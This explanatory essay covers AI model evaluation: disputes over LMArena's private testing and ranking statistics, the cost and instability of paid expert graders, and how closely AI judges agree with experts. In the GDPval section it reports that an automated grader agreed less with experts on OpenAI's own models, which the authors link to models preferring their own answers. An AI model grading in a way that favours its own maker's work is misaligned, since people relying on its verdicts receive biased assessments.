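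Singh and colleagues called the practice an unstated policy, while LMArena replied that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024. Both are partly right. The LMSYS (2024) policy lets developers test a model anonymously, see the result privately and withdraw the model, and it limits the leaderboard to publicly available models. However, it has no mention of testing many versions at once, and LMArena promised to add one.

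Whether large companies got special treatment is still disputed. LMArena wrote that it let any developer enter as many versions as its system could handle, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues did not learn that some companies were testing several versions until they contacted Arena in November 2024, and they found no private models from academic labs. This option is of little use to developers who don't know about it, and neither side has published a record of who was told.

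### The best of 27

Suppose a developer enters 27 identical copies of a model, and each collects 3,000 votes against opponents of about equal strength. Singh and colleagues calculate the standard error of a score as about 347/√n points, where n is the number of votes, which gives 6.3 points here. On average, the highest of 27 draws from a bell curve lies 2.0 standard errors above the mean, so the highest-scoring copy will score about 13 points too high by luck alone. In early September 2026, only 15 points separated first place from tenth on the text leaderboard.

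Real versions also differ in how much voters like them. The last column of this table assumes that their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points:

| Versions tested | Best score above average, identical versions | Best score above average, different versions |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 4 | 12 |
| **10** | 10 | 32 |
| **27** | 13 | 42 |
| **50** | 14 | 47 |

Singh and colleagues largely agree with LMArena about how much luck can raise a score. For 50 identical versions, LMArena calculated a gain of about 11 points. Singh and colleagues' formula gives 18, but it is an approximation that overestimates the gain for numbers this small.

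LMArena and Singh et al. disagree much more about versions that really differ. Of the 42 points in the table, only about 4 come from luck, and the other 38 come from choosing a version that voters like more. LMArena approves of this because it thinks a benchmark should help developers find their best models. Singh et al. object that a developer who tests many versions can overtake one whose models are better on average but who enters only one. Both points are valid, but choosing the version with the most charming tone does little to help a reader who wants to know which model is better at legal work.

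Nobody outside Arena and the developers knows how much real private versions differ in score, because the scores are secret. LMArena criticised an early claim that testing could add more than 100 points, because the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily. The revised text gives a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, though its summary still gives about 100 points from testing 10.

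The researchers also ran a small test on Arena. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly replied that this gap was within the margin of error, which was about 20 points for each score. But the result shows that luck alone can move a model several places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap slightly larger than their combined margin of about 34 points.

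The part of a score that comes from luck shrinks as new votes arrive. If the highest-scoring of the 27 copies collects another 3,000 votes after its release, its expected excess falls from 13 points to about 6, and after 27,000 more votes it is about 1. More votes don't remove the advantage gained by picking a version that voters really prefer.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customised for human preference. It came second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many users assumed it was the version they could download. The public version did not give the expressive, emoji-filled answers that had won the votes.

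LMArena released more than 2,000 of the battles for inspection and added the public version to the leaderboard, where it ranked far lower. In the statement Willison reproduced, LMArena wrote that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes one company testing 27 private versions before one reached second place, and that account fits this case. Luck in choosing the highest score among 27 versions could explain a drop of about a dozen points, but not such a large fall in rank. Voters preferred the experimental model in blind votes. The problem was that the leaderboard gave a high rank to a product nobody could use, and readers credited that rank to a different product.

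### Who gets the battles and the data

Arena has never shown all models equally often. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that the most frequently shown Google and OpenAI models each appeared in up to 34% of a day's sampled battles, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka. These are maximums from small samples. OpenAI's figure comes from 34 of 100 battles just after GPT-4.5 came out, and Google had about 25 models that could produce a high figure by chance, while Reka had one. Still, chance can't explain a tenfold difference. LMArena confirmed that it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience.

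Extra battles don't by themselves raise a model's score, because Arena weights votes to correct for how often it shows each pair. They do narrow the score's margin of error and give the model's developer more prompts to learn from. A developer that runs its own model receives every prompt Arena sends to it, but one that relies on another company's servers may have to request a 20% sample. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) together received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%.

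LMArena objected that the true share for open models was 40.9%, not 8.8%. The gap is mostly due to different definitions, since the revised paper's two figures for open models add up to 38.6%.

To see whether the data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model with different shares of Arena data and compared their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam |
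|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| **30%** | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| **70%** | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the "112%" gain in the paper's abstract. The researchers state in the paper, and LMArena has pointed out, that they measured it on Arena-Hard, with an AI model as the judge instead of Arena's voters. It remains unknown how much the training would have raised the model's actual arena score.

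Some gain from training on Arena data is plausible, because 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. But the Arena data replaced training data that included maths, code and multilingual tasks, and ordinary chat data from another source might also have raised the Arena-Hard score. Exam scores stayed flat, so the extra training didn't make the model more knowledgeable, which is consistent with it having mainly learned to answer Arena-style requests.

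The last complaint was about the removal of models. Arena officially listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles. This affected most models of both kinds, with 80% of proprietary models and 88% to 89% of open ones rarely appearing.

Removing models can distort the ranking if the prompts change over time. In one simulation with four models, model B beat model D in 90% of battles on one kind of task but only 20% on another. Early battles were mostly of the first kind. When D was removed before the second kind became common, B's score still included its early wins over D but not the later battles it would have lost, and the order of the models changed. The researchers made up these win rates, so the simulation shows that the problem can occur but not how large it is on Arena.

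### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, from mid-2025, and the current rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* show what became of them:

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Publish the score of every private version** | Not adopted, and developers can still withdraw a version |
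| **Cap the number of private versions, for example at three** | No stated cap; the rules now explicitly allow several versions |
| **Retire open and proprietary models at the same rate** | No such rule |
| **Choose battles to reduce uncertainty** | Public models typically have equal chances, with adjustments |
| **List all retired models** | Adopted in June 2025 |

Arena also introduced a "preliminary" label in September 2025. A model that its developer first tested anonymously keeps the label until it has collected enough votes after its release. This rule is broader than LMArena's original plan, which applied only to developers who tested more than ten versions in parallel.

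But the rules don't specify how many new votes are enough, or whether the old ones still count. If they do, the new votes reduce the effect of the lucky ones but don't eliminate it. Arena can discard old votes, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

Arena's rules now also cover cases like Maverick. A developer that wants a score before its model is generally available must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if they differ.

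### How two votes can change the winner

Even without private testing, a handful of votes can decide which model ranks first. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), researchers at MIT and IBM, found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that removing 0.003% of the votes in a Chatbot Arena dataset changed the top model. That was two votes, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*.

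Removing each possible pair of votes in turn from a dataset of 60,000 would mean refitting the ranking 1.8 billion times. Huang and colleagues instead used calculus to estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models' scores. They then removed the votes with the largest estimated effect and recalculated the scores exactly. Every change they report is therefore real, but the method can miss rankings that removing a few votes would change.

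When the leading models are nearly tied, the ranking can depend on two votes even if the confidence intervals are valid. If a model has 2,000 votes against opponents of similar strength, removing one win lowers its score by about 0.17 points, so removing two can overturn a lead of 0.3 points. But the margin of error on a score from 2,000 votes is about 15 points, so readers could already see from the published interval that either model could be ahead.

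More votes would shrink the margin of error but wouldn't increase the lead. With a million votes, the margin would be about 0.7 points, so a lead of 3 points would be beyond reasonable doubt, but removing the right 0.9% of the model's votes would still erase it. This probably explains why the sensitivity doesn't disappear as data accumulates, a finding reported in the abstract of a keynote on *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*. The test partly measures how small a lead is, and a small lead matters little to a buyer even when it is certain.

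Huang and colleagues also chose the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that random changes to a similar set of 57,477 Arena votes barely affected the overall order. To change the top model, they had to remove five carefully chosen votes or reverse three. Under a stricter test, the lower-ranked model had to overtake the other by more than both margins of error, which took 13 times as many changes on average across their datasets.

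Rankings in close contests outside AI are just as easy to change. In a set of 109,892 basketball results, removing 24 (about 0.02%) changed the leader. By contrast, changing the leader of an early web development leaderboard required removing 1.7% of the votes.

MT-Bench's ranking was even harder to change, requiring the removal of 2.74% of its votes. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its expert raters and carefully written questions. A simpler explanation is that the scores of its six models were far apart. Their finding that a ranking's fragility depends on the gap between scores supports this.

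Still, the test is useful for a reader who plans to choose a model because it ranks first. According to MIT News, people who choose the top model expect it to do better on their own, slightly different task. If the model's lead depends on two votes, they have little reason to expect that.

### Checking the ranking every day

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value if someone calculates it once, after a number of votes fixed in advance. Arena instead lists a model once its score looks stable and then keeps updating the score, and developers can announce a first place on whichever day they reach it. When the interval is checked repeatedly like this, the chance that it misses the true value at least once is higher than 5%.

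In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally good models and checked ordinary rank intervals 200 times as results came in. At least one false statement appeared in 30% to 51% of runs, instead of the intended 5%.

Their solution uses bets. In the two-model case, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and stakes a fifth of their money on model A in every vote against model B, ignoring ties. A win multiplies the money by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8. If A is no better than B, the gambler can't expect to profit, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, no matter how long the game goes on. A leaderboard's operators can therefore check after every vote and declare A better once the gambler reaches $20. If A wins 60% of votes, this takes about 150 votes.

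Ranking more models requires more evidence. With ten models, there are 90 possible statements that one model is better than another. The simplest correction for this raises the target to $1,800, and reaching it takes about 370 votes at a 60% win rate. On the text leaderboard in late November 2026, the first-place model had an expected win rate of 54% against the tenth-place model. At that rate, reaching the target would take about 2,300 direct votes between the two, even with a well-chosen stake.

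Khosravi and Huo's method covers benchmarks where all models answer the same questions and doesn't apply to Arena's votes. They credit Gu and colleagues (2026) with a version for pairwise comparisons that uses the simple correction.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) examines what happens when earlier votes influence which pair the site shows next. The only methods that stayed reliable were those that weight each vote by the probability of showing that pair. Choosing pairs based on earlier votes raised the share of runs that could confidently identify the best model from 38% to 52%, and adding predicted votes to the human ones raised it to 74%.

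### Deliberate manipulation

Someone who recognises a model behind its codename can vote for it regardless of what it wrote. Huang and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which a few hundred planted votes were enough to change the top of the ranking. This is easier when models are nearly tied, because a few votes can change their order.

Arena's defences include checks for bots, limits on votes from one internet address, and filters for unusual voting patterns and for conversations in which a model reveals its identity. In January 2026 Arena began applying its filters more consistently to all votes, and the rankings changed very little. That is mildly reassuring, but it can't show how many false votes the filters missed. Singh and colleagues didn't look for manipulation, because they had no access to Arena's raw records, but they warned that telling developers the codenames of their own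 models could make manipulation easier.

### When the ranked companies are customers

In 2024, LMSYS answered a question about conflicts of interest by saying that Chatbot Arena's only funding was gifts with "no strings attached". By mid-2025, LMArena had dropped the question from its policy page. Arena now sells evaluations to some of the developers it ranks. According to Sacra's *Arena owns model feedback loop*, Arena also sells products that route customers' requests to models, so its judgements can directly affect a developer's sales.

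LMArena's defence is that it treats all models the same and that the community's votes decide the outcome. Votes decide who wins each battle, but LMArena decides which models to show, when to retire them, which votes to filter out and how many private tests its system can handle. A company could use any of these choices to favour a customer without altering individual votes.

Publishing the data is the best protection against this. In 2025 LMArena promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July onwards so that others could reproduce it. Arena now promises to release only "portions" of the data, but still says anyone can use them to audit the leaderboard. Outsiders can check the calculation on the released votes, but not the private tests or the votes Arena removed.

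None of the studies described here shows that Arena has favoured a paying customer. However, the data in *The Leaderboard Illusion* ends in April 2025, five months before Arena launched its paid evaluations, so it can't show whether Arena has favoured customers since.

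## What expert comparison costs and why it is slow

An evaluator who doesn't trust crowd votes can pay professionals to compare answers, as OpenAI did for GDPval. Patwardhan and colleagues say they also offer an automated grader because the benchmark is expensive to build and run. They didn't publish what they paid their experts, but they describe the grading in enough detail for a rough estimate.

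### The bill for one model

Grading one model took 1,980 comparisons, with three attempts at each task and three graders per attempt. At over an hour per comparison, that is about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for one person. This is what the graders' pay would come to at three illustrative rates:

| Hourly pay | One model | Seven models, as in the 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| **$80** | about $160,000 | $1.1 million |
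| **$150** | about $300,000 | $2.1 million |
| **$400** | about $790,000 | $5.5 million |

The lowest rate is a little below what platforms typically advertised for maths and science work in December 2026, and the highest is what recruiters offered civil rights attorneys that autumn. The actual cost was probably far below the bottom row, which applies the attorneys' rate to every grader, including the concierges. The figures in the last column may also be too high, because graders sometimes ranked several pieces of work together, and each extra piece takes less time once a grader has read the request and the source files.

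OpenAI could have cut the grading cost to a ninth by having one expert judge one attempt at each task. But the scores would have been less reliable, because experts disagree and a model's performance varies between attempts.

Building GDPval also took expert time, since its 1,320 tasks went through about 6,600 reviews. Patwardhan and colleagues don't report how long the writing and reviewing took. FrontierFinance, the benchmark of large financial spreadsheets, took its designers about 27.5 hours for each set of five tasks, or 5.5 hours per task. If GDPval's tasks took as long to write and each review took an hour, the total would be about 13,900 hours, as much as grading all seven models. The evaluator also has to pay for recruitment and for any platform that supplies the experts.

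Other judges are much cheaper. Chatbot Arena paid its voters nothing, and in early 2024 it had about 8,000 votes per model, four times as many judgements as GDPval collected. Voting took the average voter little time, since they had cast fewer than three votes.

At the prices Lukassen and colleagues measured for chat answers, 1,980 verdicts from an automated judge would cost less than $15. GDPval's slides and spreadsheets take far more reading than a chat answer, so judging them would cost more. Krumdick and colleagues paid about $15 to have GPT-5.4 build a whole FrontierFinance spreadsheet. Even if each verdict cost that much, the total would be about $30,000, less than a fifth of the lowest estimate for experts.

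The grading itself doesn't have to take long. GDPval has five public tasks for each of its 44 occupations, so at nine comparisons per task, each occupation needs 45 comparisons per model. Three graders per occupation could share them and finish in two or three working days. But the evaluator would need 132 vetted professionals free in the same week, and finding, checking and scheduling them probably takes longer than the grading.

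### Advertised pay and actual pay

The highest advertised rates for experts reach hundreds of dollars an hour. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report from October, lists up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites up to $500 an hour for oncologists, on tasks that can take several hours each.

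Typical offers are lower and depend heavily on the platform. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares median rates from the platforms' own job listings. On 4 December 2026, the highest- and lowest-paying platforms in four fields were:

| Field | Highest median rate | Lowest median rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Medicine and nursing** | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| **Finance and accounting** | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
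| **Law** | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| **Software and IT** | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

For law, medicine and finance combined, Surge AI's median pay was $300 and the lowest median worldwide was $12. AITraining.jobs attributes this 25-fold difference partly to the platforms hiring in different countries. Among jobs open to US residents, the lowest median was $24, still a 12.5-fold difference. The category is broad enough to include both surgeons and bookkeepers, so these figures don't prove that one platform pays 12 times as much for the same work.

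Workers also can't tell from an advertised rate how many hours they will get or whether the rate will last. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for a March 2026 article in The Verge and New York Magazine, which a Chinese site reposted as *你可能會是下個目標*. Nearly all the workers he asked about Mercor, one of the largest platforms, said that as projects went on, they had to do more in less time for less money.

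One worker, a screenwriter, waited five weeks for a project that managers kept saying was about to start. Another, who used to work in television, turned off his time-tracking software whenever he went over the target time for a task, because he feared losing the job. If someone on $45 an hour works ten hours but records only seven, their real pay is $31.50 an hour.

Average earnings would be more informative than top offers, but the platforms' listings don't include them. Earnings vary enormously between individuals. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) mentions a radiologist who made about as much in an hour as another contractor made in a week.

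Most of these jobs involve producing training data for AI models, and only some involve grading for a benchmark. But both need the same professionals, so an independent evaluator has to compete with the AI companies' offers.

### The companies that supply experts

AI companies used to hire people mainly to write good chatbot answers and rate them. According to Dzieza, they now also pay professionals billions of dollars to write detailed criteria for good work, because most fields have no equivalent of running a program to see whether it works. Mercor, founded in 2023 as a site for recruiting engineers, moved into this business and was valued at $10 billion in 2025. Its customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic.

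Mercor reported that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, while Scale AI claimed to have more than 700,000 people with degrees. These figures aren't comparable because only Mercor's counts people who worked in a given week, and a degree alone doesn't make someone an expert rater. Surge AI instead advertises the quality of its people, who it says include lawyers who have argued before the US Supreme Court. Experts make up 30% of participants on Prolific, the platform behind the HUMAINE study, according to PYMNTS.

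The suppliers' large customers are about half a dozen AI companies, which buy expert data in bulk through contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. When one of these companies changes its plans, thousands of workers can lose their jobs at once. In November 2025, Mercor ended a project for Meta that employed around 5,000 people at $21 an hour to label videos. It then invited them to a new project, which turned out to be the same job at $16 an hour.

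Video labelling isn't expert work, but better-paid projects were unstable too. A copywriter whom Dzieza calls Katya enjoyed writing criteria for chatbot answers and was planning to rent a flat with the money. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later.

This instability is a problem for evaluators as well as workers. To compare this month's model with last month's, an evaluator needs graders who apply the same standards both times. If half of them have left, or the rest have less time per task, a change in the score may come from the grading rather than the models.

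The supply of experts also depends on the job market. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the workforce as a mix of professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees and people with full-time jobs who do this work on the side. Many are well qualified, but benchmark developers who need senior people busy in their own professions will have to pay more or wait longer.

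### Finding a grader who knows the subject

Evaluators sometimes have to be matched to problems in their own narrow specialty. A specialist in differential equations may not notice a gap in a proof about graphs. Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) therefore recruited 48 evaluators across ten fields for *QEDBENCH*, a benchmark of 272 university-level problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Each evaluator had at least taken PhD-level courses and received only problems from areas in which they had published.

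Five AI models attempted the problems, producing more than 1,300 proofs. Grading them took over 1,000 hours, or about 45 minutes of expert time per proof. Evaluators scored each proof, explained the score in writing and marked any errors in the proof. They also had to give full credit for a valid argument that differed from the reference solution, so they couldn't grade a proof just by comparing it with the reference.

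Academics are easier to vet than most professionals because their publications are easy to check. An evaluator who hires a nurse or an accountant has to rely on interviews and background checks, as OpenAI did for GDPval. Mercor automates much of its vetting. According to Contrary Research, each candidate has a 20-minute video interview with an AI agent about their CV and skills, which they can retake up to three times. Some jobs also require a written exercise.

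An AI interviewer can screen thousands of applicants and ask each one specific questions. But weak candidates can practise by retaking the interview, which mainly tests how well someone talks about their work and can't confirm that a doctor's licence is valid. Mercor also requires a background check for some jobs, including Katya's. Readers of a benchmark's results usually see only a summary of the graders' qualifications and have to trust that the evaluator checked them.

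### Second opinions and cheaper graders

Even a well-matched expert can misread a proof. Gonzalez and colleagues assigned two experts to each problem where possible and had a third settle disagreements. This at least doubles the time needed, and in small fields a third specialist may be hard to find.

Grading a FrontierFinance task took experts more than 2.5 hours on average, so Krumdick and colleagues had them grade only 10 of the 25 tasks. At $80 an hour, 2.5 hours of grading would cost $200, compared with about $15 to run an AI agent on the same task.

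They also had data annotators grade the AI agents' spreadsheets instead of a finance expert. Two or three annotators graded each spreadsheet, and a finance analyst guided them and checked their scorecards. The annotators' scores agreed very closely, with a correlation of 0.986.

When the annotators disagreed with the lead expert, it was usually about whether someone else could check, maintain and rely on the spreadsheet, and rarely about the numbers. An experienced banker would judge this better than someone who has seldom built a spreadsheet, so the savings probably came with some loss of quality where expertise matters most. Supervision by the analyst reduces this risk but uses some of the expert time that the annotators were supposed to save.

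Nobody in the study received separate pay for grading. The annotators were colleagues of the researchers, who worked at Kensho Technologies, S&P Global and MIT, and the professionals who built spreadsheets were volunteers. The benchmark would therefore cost more for an outsider who had to hire everyone.

Hiring by the hour would also have made the budget hard to predict. FrontierFinance's designers estimated that a professional would need 12.5 hours per task, but the professionals who did 10 of the tasks took 18.3 hours on average, 46% more. Krumdick and colleagues attribute the gap partly to estimates that assumed a familiar way of working and partly to the time needed to follow the rubric.

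### Secrecy and conflicts of interest

A lawyer can't simply hand over a client's file for use in a benchmark. OpenAI removed details that could identify the experts who wrote GDPval's public tasks. *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, avoided private files by starting from published Chinese court judgments. The researchers masked the real names and details, and legal experts then went through all 864 consultations to remove any that had been missed.

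On the projects Dzieza describes, managers call the AI company only "the client", and workers who find out its name aren't allowed to tell even their colleagues. This helps grading in one way, because people who don't know whose model they are judging can't deliberately favour it. But a lawyer whose firm represents an AI company, or an engineer who owns its shares, can't declare a conflict of interest if they don't know the company is involved. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to ask graders how much time they had or what instructions they received.

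Academic papers are usually more open. The QEDBench paper discloses that one author works for Helm.ai, whose models the study didn't test, and that the authors know of no financial ties to the companies whose models it tested.

### Graders who ask a chatbot

Another risk is that a grader secretly uses AI. If a lawyer pastes two memos into ChatGPT and submits its choice, the evaluator pays a lawyer's rate for an automated verdict. The evaluator may then treat that verdict as proof that experts and automated judges agree.

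Dzieza gives the example of a retail specialist who had to invent requests that an AI model would get wrong. Her target time per task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT for ideas, then had another chatbot make the result sound more human.

All the data companies forbid this, and their staff told Dzieza that they constantly struggle to screen out AI-written work. We can't tell from his interviews how common it is among graders. But a grader's choice between A and B is harder to check than a piece of writing, because it has no style to recognise. Written reasons, like those GDPval's graders gave, make copying easier to notice, though a chatbot can write those too. The retail specialist's story suggests that generous time limits may do more to prevent cheating than software that tracks every second.

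### Results for models that have been replaced

Gonzalez and colleagues chose the newest leading models available when their experts started grading, including GPT-5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came out later, so the published results describe the older versions.

The same study shows why this happens mostly with human graders. The researchers were able to include GPT-5.2 Pro as an automated judge because it only had to grade proofs they already had. Having mathematicians grade GPT-5.2 Pro's own proofs would have taken at least another 200 hours, based on the average for the first five models.

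Leading models change quickly. None of the three highest-ranked models on Arena's text leaderboard in early September 2026 was in the top three by late November. A careful, correct expert study that takes six months can therefore leave out the models a buyer is choosing between. It is still useful for questions that don't depend on the model version, such as which kinds of mistake lay readers miss. Experts can also reuse its tasks and rubrics to grade newer models.

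### Who can still afford it

AI companies can afford expert comparison. Even at $400 an hour, a $10 million contract would pay for grading at least 12 models by GDPval's method. But these companies also build the models being graded. OpenAI designed GDPval, chose the tasks and paid the graders who compared its models with its competitors'.

Companies that supply experts have the staff to run their own benchmarks, and several do. Surge AI produced the tax benchmark DAYJOB, and Mercor has a series called APEX. These suppliers test models made by some of their own customers, and a benchmark that reveals a weakness can help them sell the training data that fixes it.

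Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* found 29 suitable public benchmarks, in which only 208 of 923 US occupations had a task with at least five test prompts. Coverage was especially low in health care, where 12 of 89 practitioner occupations had such a task. Mercor would benefit if AI companies paid to fill these gaps, but the shortage is plausible because writing and grading tasks for each occupation requires people who do that job.

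Universities can recruit willing researchers as evaluators. QEDBench lists about 50 authors from more than 30 institutions, most in alphabetical order, which suggests that many evaluators became authors in return for their work. Authorship would be little incentive for experts outside academia, such as tax advisers or plumbers.

A small team can also test models on questions that experts have already judged. In LexPilot, AI models predict how a court ruled on each claim, and the actual judgment provides the answer. Two people with master's degrees in law checked the cases while the benchmark was being built, but testing a new model doesn't require hiring a lawyer. However, predicting a ruling is only part of giving good legal advice.

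An organisation with one specific question may not need a study as large as GDPval. Suppose a housing charity wants to know which of two models gives tenants better answers. Two housing lawyers could each compare 200 pairs of short replies at five minutes per pair, or about 33 hours in total. At $141 an hour, the highest platform median for law, this would cost about $4,700. The win rate would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, enough to detect a clear difference but not a slight one. The charity would have to pay the lawyers again whenever it considered switching to a newer model.

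## How far experts agree, and when a model can grade in their place

If an AI model could judge the replies as the housing charity's lawyers do, the charity wouldn't have to pay them again for every new model. But lawyers disagree with each other, so no judge could match all of them. Disagreement is common even among specialists in one field. In 2014 the AI conference NeurIPS sent 166 papers to two separate committees, and each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. A repeat in 2021 gave a similar result, according to *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026).

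### The five-point gap in GDPval

Experts who graded the same work for GDPval agreed with each other 71% of the time. The automated grader, which Patwardhan and colleagues built from GPT-5, agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Both figures count it as half an agreement when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner.

Both figures also depend on how strong the tested models are, and were highest for the weakest ones. This is partly because graders agree by chance more often when one side usually wins. A buyer choosing between strong models should expect less agreement than the averages suggest.

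A five-point gap in agreement understates the difference between the graders. If every comparison has a right verdict, there are no ties, and experts make mistakes independently and equally often, then two experts who agree 71% of the time are each right about 82% of the time. A grader that agrees with them 66% of the time is right about 75% of the time. It therefore makes about 25 mistakes per 100 comparisons, while an expert makes about 18.

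Collecting three judgments instead of one widens the gap between experts and the model. The majority of three such experts would be right about 92% of the time, because two correct experts can outvote a mistaken one. Asking the same model three times would leave its accuracy near 75% if it repeats its mistakes.

The model's mistakes may also favour OpenAI. Its agreement with experts was weaker on work by OpenAI's stronger models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to models' tendency to prefer their own answers. The difficulty of the comparisons can't fully explain the weaker agreement, since the experts judged the same files. But an agreement rate doesn't show whether the mistakes favoured OpenAI's models.

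The 66% also leaves out 12 of the 220 public tasks, which the grader often couldn't handle. The grader had no internet access, could run only one programming language, and struggled with sounds other than speech.

The newer Gemini judge that Zeinali and colleagues used on GDPval tasks reached 72%, but on so few comparisons that its true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%. That result doesn't show that newer judges have closed the gap.

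### Model graders that pass flawed work

QEDBench, the benchmark of university-level proofs, gives a more detailed picture of a model grader's mistakes. Gonzalez and colleagues had seven models mark the same proofs as the mathematicians, on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted 0.9 or more as a pass:

| | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Valid proofs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experts** | 67.7% | – | – |
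| **DeepSeek-V3** | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| **GPT-5.2 Pro** | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the experts', but only because its mistakes partly offset each other. Out of 1,000 proofs, the experts would pass 677. DeepSeek-V3 would pass 722, but 211 of its verdicts would be wrong, because it would fail about 83 valid proofs and pass about 128 flawed ones. The two approximate figures are calculated from the others.

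The mistakes also varied by subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's marks averaged 0.36 higher than the experts'. In complex analysis, Grok 4's were 0.15 lower, possibly because it marked proofs down for leaving out routine steps that the experts didn't require. Marks that are too high can hide a model's weaknesses. By the experts' marks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed every problem on differential equations but only 27.3% of those in combinatorics, where several judges' marks were too high.

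Gonzalez and colleagues also tried a stricter rubric, which penalised proofs for using advanced theorems without deriving them. GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts fell only from 0.69 to 0.67, and the researchers conclude that more detailed instructions bring diminishing returns. However, the experts had marked the proofs only by the original rubric, so a judge that followed the stricter one perfectly would have agreed with them less. The test is therefore weak evidence on whether better instructions help.

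The largest gap between a model and experts comes from a Polish legal exam. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, had three AI models write a judgment for the exam that qualifies lawyers to rule on public procurement disputes. The official committee marked the judgments, and so did GPT-4o, which had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis:

| Writer | Committee's mark out of 100 | GPT-4o's mark out of 100 |
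|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1** | 37 | 88 |
| **Claude 4 Sonnet** | 30 | 90 |
| **Bielik 2.6, a Polish model** | 8 | 85 |

The pass mark was 50, so GPT-4o would have passed three candidates that the committee failed. For the use of legal provisions, it gave each judgment 28 points out of 30 and the committee gave each one zero. GPT-4o and the committee gave similar marks for the language of the two stronger judgments. Even the committee members at first thought the judgments looked legally valid, and found the faults only on closer reading. GPT-4o is now an old model and marked only three texts, so this result doesn't measure how well current models grade, but it does show that a model can mark wrongly even when it has a correct reference answer.

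Model judges can also miss differences between models. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (Aftahee, Farhad and colleagues, 2025) compared four models on 250 questions that people in Bangladesh had asked in a Facebook group. Three lawyers rated the answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini significantly higher than those from the other three models, while the model judge found no difference.

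### Model graders that are too strict

Model graders aren't always generous. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) compared seven models with university teaching assistants on 56 student projects. All seven gave lower marks on average. These are four of them:

| Grader | Average difference from the teaching assistants, out of 100 | Correlation with their marks |
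|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | −6 | 0.46 |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | −10 | 0.69 |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | −41 | 0.74 |
| **GPT-6 Sol** | −48 | 0.61 |

Opus 5.5 was among the harshest graders, but it ranked the projects most like the teaching assistants did. An evaluator who wants a ranking could use it as it is, and one who wants marks could raise them to remove most of the gap. Haiku 4.5's average mark was close to the teaching assistants', but it was the worst at telling good projects from bad ones. The teaching assistants may also have been too kind, since they were marking students who were still learning.

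Harsh graders don't necessarily notice more errors. Alexander took a finished project that averaged 95% and planted one error at a time. When the project used invented data, six of the seven graders gave it zero, as the rubric required, but Haiku 4.5 gave it full marks. A wrong headline result lowered the score by only 3 points on average. The rubric may be partly responsible, because it spreads 108 points over 26 items, which limits how much one error can lower the score. An evaluator who thinks a wrong headline result should fail a project needs a pass/fail rule for it, like those in FrontierFinance.

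### What raises agreement

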